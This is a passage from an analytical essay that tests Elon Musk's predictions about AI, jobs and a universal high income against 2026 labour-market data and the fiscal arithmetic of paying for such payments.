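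The preference for people may also weaken as machines improve. Korinek and Suh argue that if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving prisoners' fates to a biased person. Restrepo makes the same point about medicine and therapy. A parent might prefer a human doctor for a sick child, but not if the AI were clearly more likely to save the child's life. This argument is strongest where customers care most about the result, and weaker for a wedding singer or a football team, where the human performance is much of what people pay for.

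Demand for human service would create jobs, but it wouldn't make them optional. A former driver whose only way to make a living was cooking for robot owners would still need the job, and would depend on the owners continuing to prefer human cooks.

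## What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The clearest change is in the United States, where companies are hiring fewer people for office work, especially young people. Economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

Weak job growth is not in itself a sign that machines are replacing people. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut jobs in a month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. A lack of new workers may explain this. Levanon (2026), in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, notes that the US working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration policy has had a major effect on the labour market. If the number of workers isn't growing, unemployment can stay steady without new jobs.

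### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

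But total cuts fell by 41% over the same period, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI cuts rose from about 55,000 to 142,393, which implies that cuts for other reasons roughly halved, from about 1.1 million to 540,000. AI's share has therefore grown partly because companies are making fewer cuts for other reasons. The AI cuts amount to less than 0.1% of the US workforce.

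The count also depends on what companies choose to say. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. The AI figure can also change sharply from month to month. November's was more than 16 times October's. Some of the plans are long-term. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to cut its product supply staff by 20 to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says it is new for consumer goods makers and insurers to cite AI. In the past, mainly technology companies did so.

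A count of layoffs also misses everyone a company decided not to hire.

### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present. If that trend had continued, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer. The researchers found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

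The size of the shortfall depends on the trend used to calculate it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which is less than half of the 1.5 million. The rest is growth that the researchers expected based on earlier years. They mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. A shortage of workers is a less convincing explanation, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

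The timing also suggests that AI didn't start the decline. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and few companies can have reorganised office work around it within weeks. AI may still have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons. Output in these industries has continued to grow while employment has fallen.

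In the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) also finds that the problem is hiring. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations that are more *exposed* to AI, meaning that AI can do more of their tasks. The rise is largest among young workers. People in these occupations aren't losing their jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

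Longer job searches raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. For example, if 1% of an occupation's workers lose their jobs each month and take three months to find another, about 3% are unemployed at any time. If the search takes four months, about 4% are unemployed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths.

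Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, with 89 workers for every 100 at the start instead of 110. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

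The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model, but did not fall similarly where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is a cause, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt the first group of occupations more than the second.

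The researchers tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, while allowing for other differences between them. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Difference allowed for | Employment growth in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
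| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected offices.

Education is a more serious problem for the study, because allowing for it halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates.

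Over-hiring explains only part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, through late 2022, reversed the earlier gain, but the fall continued for another three and a half years.

The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. ADP's larger clients dominate the sample, which also has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the economy does. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a 13% gap between the most and least exposed occupations, while a large government survey shows about 2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference between the two estimates mainly to education, health care and public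 administration. They say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

### Why studies of the whole workforce find so little

As of October 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution had found no "discernible disruption" to jobs since ChatGPT's release (Nolan, 2025). They examined the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations most at risk should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the mix as broadly stable over 33 months. Most of the shifts the researchers found had begun by 2021.

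A year later, in its update of 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yale's result and the payroll study can both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers is only about 1% of all workers. Yale's method measures the whole workforce, so it is good at ruling out a large, general loss of jobs but could easily miss a shortfall this small, especially if the true one is smaller than estimated.

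In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that of older graduates and of young people without degrees. They found no significant increase relative to either group. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so a study of unemployment would miss a change that a study of occupations exposed to AI would pick up. The survey sample is also small, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

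Researchers disagree even about when the change began. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* discusses work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and they think rising interest rates fit that timing better. Their finding is strong evidence that AI didn't start the decline, but it can't explain why the gap among young workers widened again in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

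The evidence on pay also conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study found almost the reverse, a change in employment but little change in pay. In the Apollo paper, the slowdown in wage growth was largest among low earners, at 24.3% for service workers, while the best-paid workers had no significant loss. Low-paid workers had received unusually large rises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so part of the later slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

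### How much employers use AI

Limited use of AI is one reason to expect small effects on jobs. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to the Census Bureau. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in its 2026 survey that 37% of companies had noticed any effect from AI on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

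Productivity, or output per hour of work, has improved most in the industries that use AI most. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cites an analysis by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian, which found that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance rose from a trend of 2.2% a year to 5.0% a year after 2022. Only about 15% of jobs seem to be affected so far. It is unclear how much of the productivity growth came from AI rather than ordinary cost-cutting, because output per hour also rises when a company that hired too many people in 2021 manages with fewer.

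Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is less impressed by the signs of productivity gains, which he called "debatable and not large" in a November 2026 essay, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those increases came from spending on AI and would have been the same even if the data centres had replaced no human work.

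Yet Furman also thinks about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis his council did with roughly 35. Both opinions are reasonable, because an organisation has to rearrange its work before it can manage with ten people, and it may prefer to keep all 35 and ask for more analysis. Casey Mulligan, another former council economist, said AI tools he built for two federal offices had increased the demand for economists.

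### What the figures would look like if Musk were right

The figures so far are much too small to show that work is about to become optional, but a rapid change can look small ten years before it is complete. Even if AI is responsible for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, the assumption most favorable to Musk's prediction, they equal about 1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States.

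If the number doubled every 18 months, it would cover nearly all 160 million jobs in ten years. If it instead grew by about 375,000 a year, the average for the four years since ChatGPT's release, it would reach just over 5 million, or about 3% of jobs. By the end of 2030, the first path would have reached about 9.5 million jobs and the second only 3 million, so economists should be able to tell which path jobs are following well before 2036.

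Even that test could fail, because total employment might hardly change for years if demand for workers stays strong during the transition, as Musk expects. Productivity is a better test in that case, because output per hour has to rise whether or not displaced workers find new jobs.

Musk expects a billion robots to produce more than all of humanity within a decade. That would at least double world output, which requires growth of a little over 7% a year for ten years. The world economy grows at roughly 3% a year, and Basmajian estimates that growth has reached 5.0% in the three American industries that use AI most. If world growth is still near 3% in 2031, output would have to rise by about 11 to 12% a year for the remaining five years to double within the decade.

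Almost all the studies concern office work, because too few humanoid robots do useful jobs to show up in employment data. The robot half of Musk's prediction, which matters most to him, therefore remains untested. In his March 2026 slides, Levanon listed a shortage of blue-collar workers among the main features of the US labour market.

Most official and business forecasts are much less dramatic than Musk's. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that most of these jobs would change rather than disappear. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) say the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation,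 and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

These forecasts assume that people will still be better than machines at a lot of work in the mid-2030s, which Musk disputes. The small effects on jobs in 2026 can't settle that disagreement, but they are evidence against the claim that AI has already made large numbers of workers unnecessary.

### Whether anyone's work has become optional

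If work were becoming optional, people would work shorter hours, retire earlier or leave the workforce, and would do so without becoming poorer. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showed no such change by 2025. Private-sector employees worked just over 34 hours a week, and about 62% of people aged 16 and over had a job or were looking for one. Both figures were close to those for 2022. Nearly one in five people aged 65 and over was still in the workforce.

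Humlum and Vestergaard's study of 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms in Denmark found that AI tools had no significant effect on wages or hours in 2023 and 2024 (summarised in Digital Applied, 2026). AI tools were far weaker then, so the result is a poor guide to how AI could affect working hours now.

A fall in participation would be ambiguous, because the share of people in the workforce drops both when a population ages and when people give up looking for work. Fairlie and Wu counted recent graduates who weren't looking for a job but said they wanted one. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, although the increase was within its usual range in 2026. Work isn't optional in Musk's sense for these graduates, because they want a job and don't have one.

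Some people who own shares in AI companies have presumably become rich enough to stop working. For people who live on wages, a good job market offers a more limited freedom. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who argues that workers have more options when employers compete for them. A person with three job offers can turn down a bad one. That freedom has probably shrunk in the occupations most exposed to AI, where people now take longer to find work.

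## How a universal high income would be paid for

If machines do most of the work, people will need an income that doesn't come from wages. Musk proposed several times in 2026 that the federal government send people checks. He didn't say how large the checks would be, and he has said more about creating the money than about raising it through taxes.

### What Musk has proposed

On 29 January Musk wrote on X that the US government should send money to all citizens from its "magic money computers", his name for the systems that issue federal payments, provided that the output of goods and services grows faster than the money supply (Shaikh, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Optimus, Space AI Could Outperform Good, Services Generated*). On 17 April he called a universal high income, sent out as federal checks, "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". That post drew more than 32 million views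 within hours (The Washington Times, 2026). In June he wrote that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people", and in July he told The Economist that governments should simply "issue people cheques".

Musk gives no amount in any of these statements. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* notes that even sympathetic readers have struggled to find a dollar figure or a funding plan in what he has written. He also hasn't said what would trigger the payments, such as a date or a certain level of unemployment.

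It is also unclear who would get the money. The Washington Times described the April proposal as payments to Americans displaced by AI, but the word "universal" and the January post suggest that everyone would get them. Paying $100,000 a year to one person for each of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing from the US economy would cost $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. Paying the same amount to all of the country's roughly 267 million adults would cost about 178 times as much.

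The cheaper version would be hard to run. Economists can't tell how many of the missing jobs are due to AI, so an official would struggle to decide whether AI is the reason a particular applicant has no job. A graduate who was never hired couldn't show that she lost a job to AI. Unemployment insurance also leaves her out because it depends on previous employment. In *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, Rogelberg (2026) mentions this gap as one reason the economist Ioana Marinescu has studied a universal basic income as a response to AI.

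### What the payments would cost

The United States produces about $31 trillion a year, or $116,000 per adult. If a high income means $100,000 a year, paying it to every adult would cost $26.7 trillion annually, or 86% of that output. Musk has said he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax", but his whole fortune was worth a little over $1.1 trillion when SpaceX listed its shares in June. Dividing it equally would give each adult a one-time payment of about $4,100.

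A government could perhaps spend a quarter of GDP on the payments. All US taxes are now about a quarter of GDP, according to *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Taxes would therefore have to roughly double as a share of the economy, unless the payments replaced existing programmes such as Social Security. A quarter of today's GDP would pay each adult about $29,000 a year. For the same share to pay $100,000, GDP would have to grow to about $107 trillion at today's prices, or 3.4 times its present size. The table shows how long that would take if the number of adults stayed the same.

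| Annual growth | Years until GDP reaches $107 trillion |
|---|---|
| 2% | 62 |
| 3% | 42 |
| 5% | 25 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 18% | 7 |

The long-run American growth rate is roughly 2% a year per person, and growth eventually reaches 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios. The economy would have to grow by about 13% a year, starting now, to reach $107 trillion by 2036, the year Musk gave The Economist.

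AI without robots would not raise output nearly enough to pay for a universal high income. At the G20 meeting on 1 September, Musk estimated a gain of 20 to 30% in world output, according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026), and he later repeated the estimate to Isaacson. If US output grew by the same percentage, a quarter of the country's GDP would pay each adult $35,000 to $38,000 instead of $29,000. Even the entire worldwide gain, at most $30 trillion a year, would only just cover the payments to Americans.

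Musk's forecast for robots would make the economy large enough to pay for a universal high income. At the same meeting he said that humanoid robots could make the gain ten times larger, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*. An increase of 200 to 300% would raise US GDP to between $93 trillion and $124 trillion, and a quarter of that would pay each adult between $87,000 and $116,000. Musk's proposal is therefore at least consistent with his own forecast for robots, but the cost is manageable only if that forecast comes true.

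These figures are gross costs, but supporters of a basic income usually prefer to count the net cost. A surgeon who receives $20,000 and pays $20,000 more in tax is no better or worse off, so her payment has no net cost. Karl Widerquist, who has argued for a basic income for decades, estimates that one just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP (Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*). That must be a net figure, because 2.67% of GDP is about $3,100 per adult, far below the poverty line.

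A basic income would have a low net cost today because most people have jobs and could pay much of the money back in tax. A universal high income would lose most of this advantage if people needed it because they had lost their jobs. If nine adults in ten had no other income, only the remaining tenth could pay the money back, and the net cost would be about $24 trillion of the $26.7 trillion total.

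### Whether the checks would cause inflation

In July Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist objected to Musk that creating money without new revenue causes inflation. According to Il Foglio (2026), Musk replied that the money supply can grow without inflation as long as the supply of goods and services grows faster. He expects the problem to be deflation, or falling prices.

Economists often analyse this with a simple equation:

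money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for newly produced goods and services. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful if velocity doesn't change much. Suppose a country has $20 trillion in money and a velocity of 1.5, which are close to the real figures for the United States. People then spend $30 trillion a year, which buys $30 trillion of output at today's prices.

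Musk is right that if output grows by 10% in a year, the government can create 10% more money, or $2 trillion, without raising prices. But that is only about $7,500 per adult. After twelve years of such growth, the government could create about $6.3 trillion in a year, or $23,500 per adult, still less than a quarter of $100,000. The amount falls short because the stock of money can grow only as fast as output without raising prices, while the payments have to be made in full every year. For new money alone to fund payments worth a quarter of GDP without raising prices, output would have to grow by about 37% a year.

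Even this is generous, because commercial banks create most of the money when they lend. If the government created all of it, the banks would have to stop.

Now suppose the government creates $26.7 trillion and sends everyone $100,000 while output is still $30 trillion. The money supply rises from $20 trillion to $46.7 trillion, and if velocity stays the same, prices rise by about 133%. Each $100,000 check buys what $43,000 bought before. If the government sends the same checks again the next year, prices rise by another 57%, and each check buys what $27,000 bought originally. Cash savings lose most of their value.

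If people save their checks instead of spending them, money changes hands less often, which could limit price increases for a while. But they can spend the savings later, and they have good reason to hurry when they expect prices to rise.

A much smaller plan shows the same danger. On 9 September President Trump promised $5,000 to each adult citizen if Republicans won the midterm elections, which would cost about $1.3 trillion. Axios' *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* (2026) points out that inflation had been high for nearly six years and that the economy was at full employment, with little spare capacity to meet extra demand. President Biden's $1.9 trillion stimulus of 2021, which included $1,400 payments, contributed to the inflation that followed, even though more people were out of work then. Vice President Vance said tariffs would pay for Trump's checks, but tariffs bring in only about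 $300 billion a year.

A government can fund the payments through taxes instead of creating money. Taxpayers then spend less as recipients spend more, so total spending changes little. Widerquist calls Musk's inflation claim possible but wishful, and expects that wealthier people will have to pay more tax to keep prices under control.

Musk has also made a stronger claim, that the payments are needed to stop prices from falling. In a post quoted in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*, he wrote that without them there would be "massive disinflation". (Strictly, disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, and deflation that they fall.) Under the equation, prices would fall if output rose sharply while the money supply stayed the same. But a central bank can also increase the money supply by cutting interest rates or buying bonds, so checks are only one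 remedy. The amount of money needed to stop deflation also need not match the amount needed to give everyone a high income.

### Whether faster growth would solve the debt

Musk has claimed since at least November 2025, when Nikhil Kamath interviewed him, that only AI and robots can solve the US debt (Fortune, 2025). When he repeated the claim in February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why, in that case, he had tried to cut spending at DOGE. Musk replied that he was worried about waste and fraud (Fortune, 2026).

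The US debt is more than $38 trillion, or about 123% of GDP. What matters for the government's ability to carry it is how that percentage changes:

change in debt ratio = debt ratio × (interest rate − growth) / (1 + growth) + primary deficit

The *primary deficit* is the amount by which spending, excluding interest, exceeds revenue, expressed here as a share of GDP. The total deficit is $1.9 trillion and interest is about $1 trillion, so the primary deficit is roughly 3% of GDP. Growth in this formula includes inflation because the government owes a fixed number of dollars. In fiscal 2025 the government paid $1.22 trillion in interest, which implies an average rate of about 3.2% on its debt.

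| Case | Growth including inflation | Interest rate | Yearly change in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today | 4% | 3.2% | Up 2 points |
| Output grows 10%, prices rise 2% | 12% | 3.2% | Down 7 points |
| The same, but interest rates rise by as much as growth | 12% | 11.2% | Up 2 points |
| Output grows 10%, prices fall 10% | −1% | 3.2% | Up 8 points |

If interest rates stayed low, rapid growth would shrink the debt ratio quickly, as Musk expects. But rates would probably rise, because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, and companies would compete to borrow for data centres and robot factories. In the standard model of saving that Korinek and Lockwood use, one extra percentage point of growth in people's consumption raises interest rates by about one point, at least with the simplest preferences they consider. In that case, the debt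 ratio would rise as fast as it does today.

Higher interest rates would raise the government's costs gradually, because most existing bonds pay a fixed rate until they mature. That delay would help the government if growth came suddenly. But rates are already a problem without an AI boom. In September the government was paying 4.92% to borrow for ten years, close to a 19-year high. At that rate, interest on the whole debt would cost about $1.9 trillion a year.

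The last row of the table is a problem for Musk's forecast because he predicts both rapid growth and falling prices. If output doubled and prices halved, GDP in dollars would not change, and neither would the burden of the debt. The Miami Herald similarly points out that deflation makes borrowers repay old loans with more valuable dollars. To grow out of the debt, the government would have to prevent the deflation that Musk expects.

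A boom might also shrink the primary deficit if tax receipts grew faster than spending. A universal high income would add many times that amount to the deficit unless new taxes paid for it.

Congress could also stop the debt ratio from rising without relying on AI and robots. At today's interest and growth rates, this would take tax increases or spending cuts worth about 2% of GDP, or a little over $600 billion a year. Those measures would be very unpopular, and Musk may be right, as a political judgement, that Congress won't adopt them.

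### Tax revenue when wages shrink

Governments now get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so automation could weaken their finances even as it makes their countries richer. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, and wages are 60% of national income. It collects 24% of national income in tax. If the wage share falls to 10% and the tax rates stay the same, tax revenue falls to 16.5% of national income.

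Tax revenue in dollars would still rise if output grew enough. An economy of $107 trillion taxed at 16.5% yields $17.6 trillion, more than twice what an economy of $31 trillion yields at 24%. But the payments alone would cost $26.7 trillion, and the revenue would also have to cover hospitals, schools and the army.

Raising the tax on wages would not solve the problem for long. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could ever collect this way:

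maximum revenue ÷ output = *s* / (1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people adjust their hours when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only 9.5% when the labour share is 10%. Collecting that 9.5% would require a tax rate of about 95%.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a model of much milder automation. It simulates the European Union, where most governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for services such as health care. In the main scenario, capital takes over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of GDP, because tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy while people want public services to grow along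 with their incomes.

The result depends on that last assumption. If governments keep public services at their old level, the deficit improves by 1.5 points instead. Governments can therefore benefit from automation at existing tax rates, provided they let public spending shrink as a share of the economy. This counts against a universal high income, which would raise that share by more than almost any policy in history. The study doesn't model unemployment, and wages rise in its main scenario, so a universal high income could be even harder to fund if Musk is right about jobs.

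The study also finds that countries fare worse when foreigners own the machines, because some of the income goes abroad, where the owners spend it and may pay tax on it. Musk told the G20 meeting that AI data centres would bring host countries tax revenue and fees, according to IANS (2026). But a host country that taxed only a small part of the centres' earnings could not pay its people a high income from that revenue.

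### Capital, consumption or computing

Governments could instead tax the owners of the machines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax (Knight, 2026, in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). If wages made up 10% of national income and were taxed at 30%, the government would have to tax capital income at about 52% to collect half of national income, roughly enough to fund both today's government spending and the payments.

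A high tax on capital income makes building robots less profitable, so companies build fewer. If it cut annual growth from 10% to 8%, the economy would take 16 years to reach $107 trillion instead of 13. The slower growth may be worth accepting, since growth alone would not provide an income to people without wages. A capital gains tax has a different weakness, because owners usually pay it only when they sell. Musk's wealth rose by about $180 billion on the day SpaceX listed, and he would owe no capital gains tax on that until he sold shares.

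Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on consumption as long as people still do most of the consuming. It taxes owners when they spend their wealth, however they acquired it, without making saving less attractive. They estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all current US taxes. By the same method, raising half of GDP would require a 75% tax. Someone who spent all of a $100,000 payment would pay about $43,000 of it in tax, so the payment would have to be larger to provide the same standard of living.

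A consumption tax also raises little from people who don't consume much, and Musk told Isaacson that one person can consume only so much. If owners put their income into more robots, or into launchers on the Moon, the government couldn't tax that income until somebody spent it, but people without wages would need money every year.

Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems own the capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss that output, so they recommend taxing the capital directly, taking part of it each year and leaving the rest to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. With different preferences and capital that earns 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%. Such capital is worth five years of its output, so a 4% tax would take at least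 a fifth of output each year and an 11% tax more than half. Either tax could support large payments to people, provided the AI systems paid it.

Taxes on computing combine features of the others. AI companies often charge by the *token*, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. A tax on the tokens a family uses to plan its holiday is a consumption tax. If a hospital pays the same tax on the tokens it uses to read scans, scans cost more and the hospital has a reason to use less AI. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses as long as people do most of the consuming. They would likewise tax a cleaning robot's services to households but not factory robots.

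Such taxes need clear definitions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the proposals, mentions earlier doubts about whether officials could define and administer a robot tax. A humanoid is clearly a robot, but it is less clear whether a dishwasher should count as one because it also does work that people used to do.

Other research supports taxing AI in production under certain conditions. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile when people who do cognitive work start to consider switching to manual jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a token tax reduces income inequality in the short run if the government divides the proceeds equally among everyone. The reduction is smaller if the money subsidises wages, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI.

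The best thing for any of these governments to tax would be what economists call *rent*, meaning income above what is needed to get someone to supply something. If a plot of land becomes more valuable because a robot factory opens next door, the landowner did nothing to earn the increase, and taxing it won't reduce the supply of land. Monopoly profits are similar in principle, but in practice they are hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded, and Tesla's shareholders would argue that their investment was risky.

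### Public ownership and grants of computing power

A government could also own part of the machines instead of taxing them. If capital received 90% of the income in a $107 trillion economy, a public fund that owned 28% of all capital would be entitled to $26.7 trillion a year. But companies reinvest much of what they earn. If they reinvested half, the fund would need to own about 55% of all capital to receive that much in cash.

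Korinek and Lockwood favor such funds because the funds work as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns little, but people still have wages. If AI replaces most workers, the fund's income rises as wages fall.

Most governments own far less than that, and buying that much would be expensive. If the United States bought $1 trillion of shares today and their value rose twentyfold, a 4% annual payout would then give each adult about $3,000 a year. The shares might not be a bargain either, because investors who expect robots to succeed have already pushed up their price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses a cheaper option, an equity tax, which AI companies would pay by giving the public some of their shares. Companies could also promise to share any exceptional profits, known as a *windfall clause*, though such promises are voluntary.

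Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once favoured a cash basic income and backed a study of $1,000 payments. In 2026 he told The Atlantic that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. According to Knight, he now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of AI's computing power for everyone.

If a government gave each person a trillion tokens a year to use or sell, they would be worth $100,000 at 10 cents per million. But hardly anyone could use that many, and if hundreds of millions of people tried to sell them, the price would fall. At a tenth of a cent per million, they would be worth only $1,000. People could still use them to get legal advice or a film script, but selling them would do much less to cover the rent.

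Giving people a fixed share of all computing power would be safer than giving them a fixed number of tokens. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so a quarter of the computing power would bring in roughly a quarter of the income. Such a grant would amount to public ownership, and someone would first have to take the computing power from its current owners or buy it from them.

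### Whether it would bankrupt governments

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser at India's finance ministry, replied to Musk's April post that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He also argued that AI will create new jobs, and that its output won't outpace money and demand by enough to prevent inflation.

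At today's output, Sanyal is right, although a government that borrows in its own currency would be more likely to cause severe inflation than to run out of money. Payments of $26.7 trillion would be more than three times what American governments collect in tax. A quarter of US GDP would pay each American adult $29,000. India could not come close to paying its adults even that much, because its output per person is a small fraction of the American level.

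One reply to Sanyal is that Musk expects output to be much higher than it is today. If GDP were $107 trillion, the same payments would take a quarter of it, and total public spending would be about half. Public spending in France is already more than half of GDP, and the country has debts but is not bankrupt. So the disagreement is mainly about whether output will rise that much.

If Sanyal is right about new jobs and most people go on earning good wages, they could pay back in taxes much of what they received, and the net cost would be far below $26.7 trillion. The proposal would be much more expensive in the case Musk predicts, in which people have no wages to tax.

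A government could limit what it owes by promising a share of GDP instead of a fixed sum. It could, for example, divide a quarter of GDP equally among all adults, and the payments would rise if robots made the country richer. But they would be modest for years. A bookkeeper who lost her job in 2028 would get about $35,000 a year, even if the economy had grown by 10% in each of the two previous years.

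## Whether money and savings would stop mattering

Musk advises people not to save for old age. On 29 October 2026 he wrote on X that there was no point in putting money aside for the distant future, because of the coming "super intelligent abundance". The quoted phrase comes from Pavithran's *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, and the date from Terzo's *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless* (2026). He had responded similarly in December 2025 to the investor Ray Dalio's plan to contribute to "Trump accounts", which are investment accounts for American children. According to InternetUA, he said there would be no poverty and so no need to save.

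He gave the advice at more length on the Moonshots podcast in January, telling listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" because it wouldn't matter in 10 or 20 years. He said this would be so "if any of the things that we've said are true", a condition the October post doesn't include.

Musk said savings would stop mattering if "any" of his predictions came true. Nobody would need savings if everyone could have whatever they want, but several of his predictions could come true while people still needed money for retirement. For example, he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by about 2030, but retirees with access to that AI could still have rent to pay.

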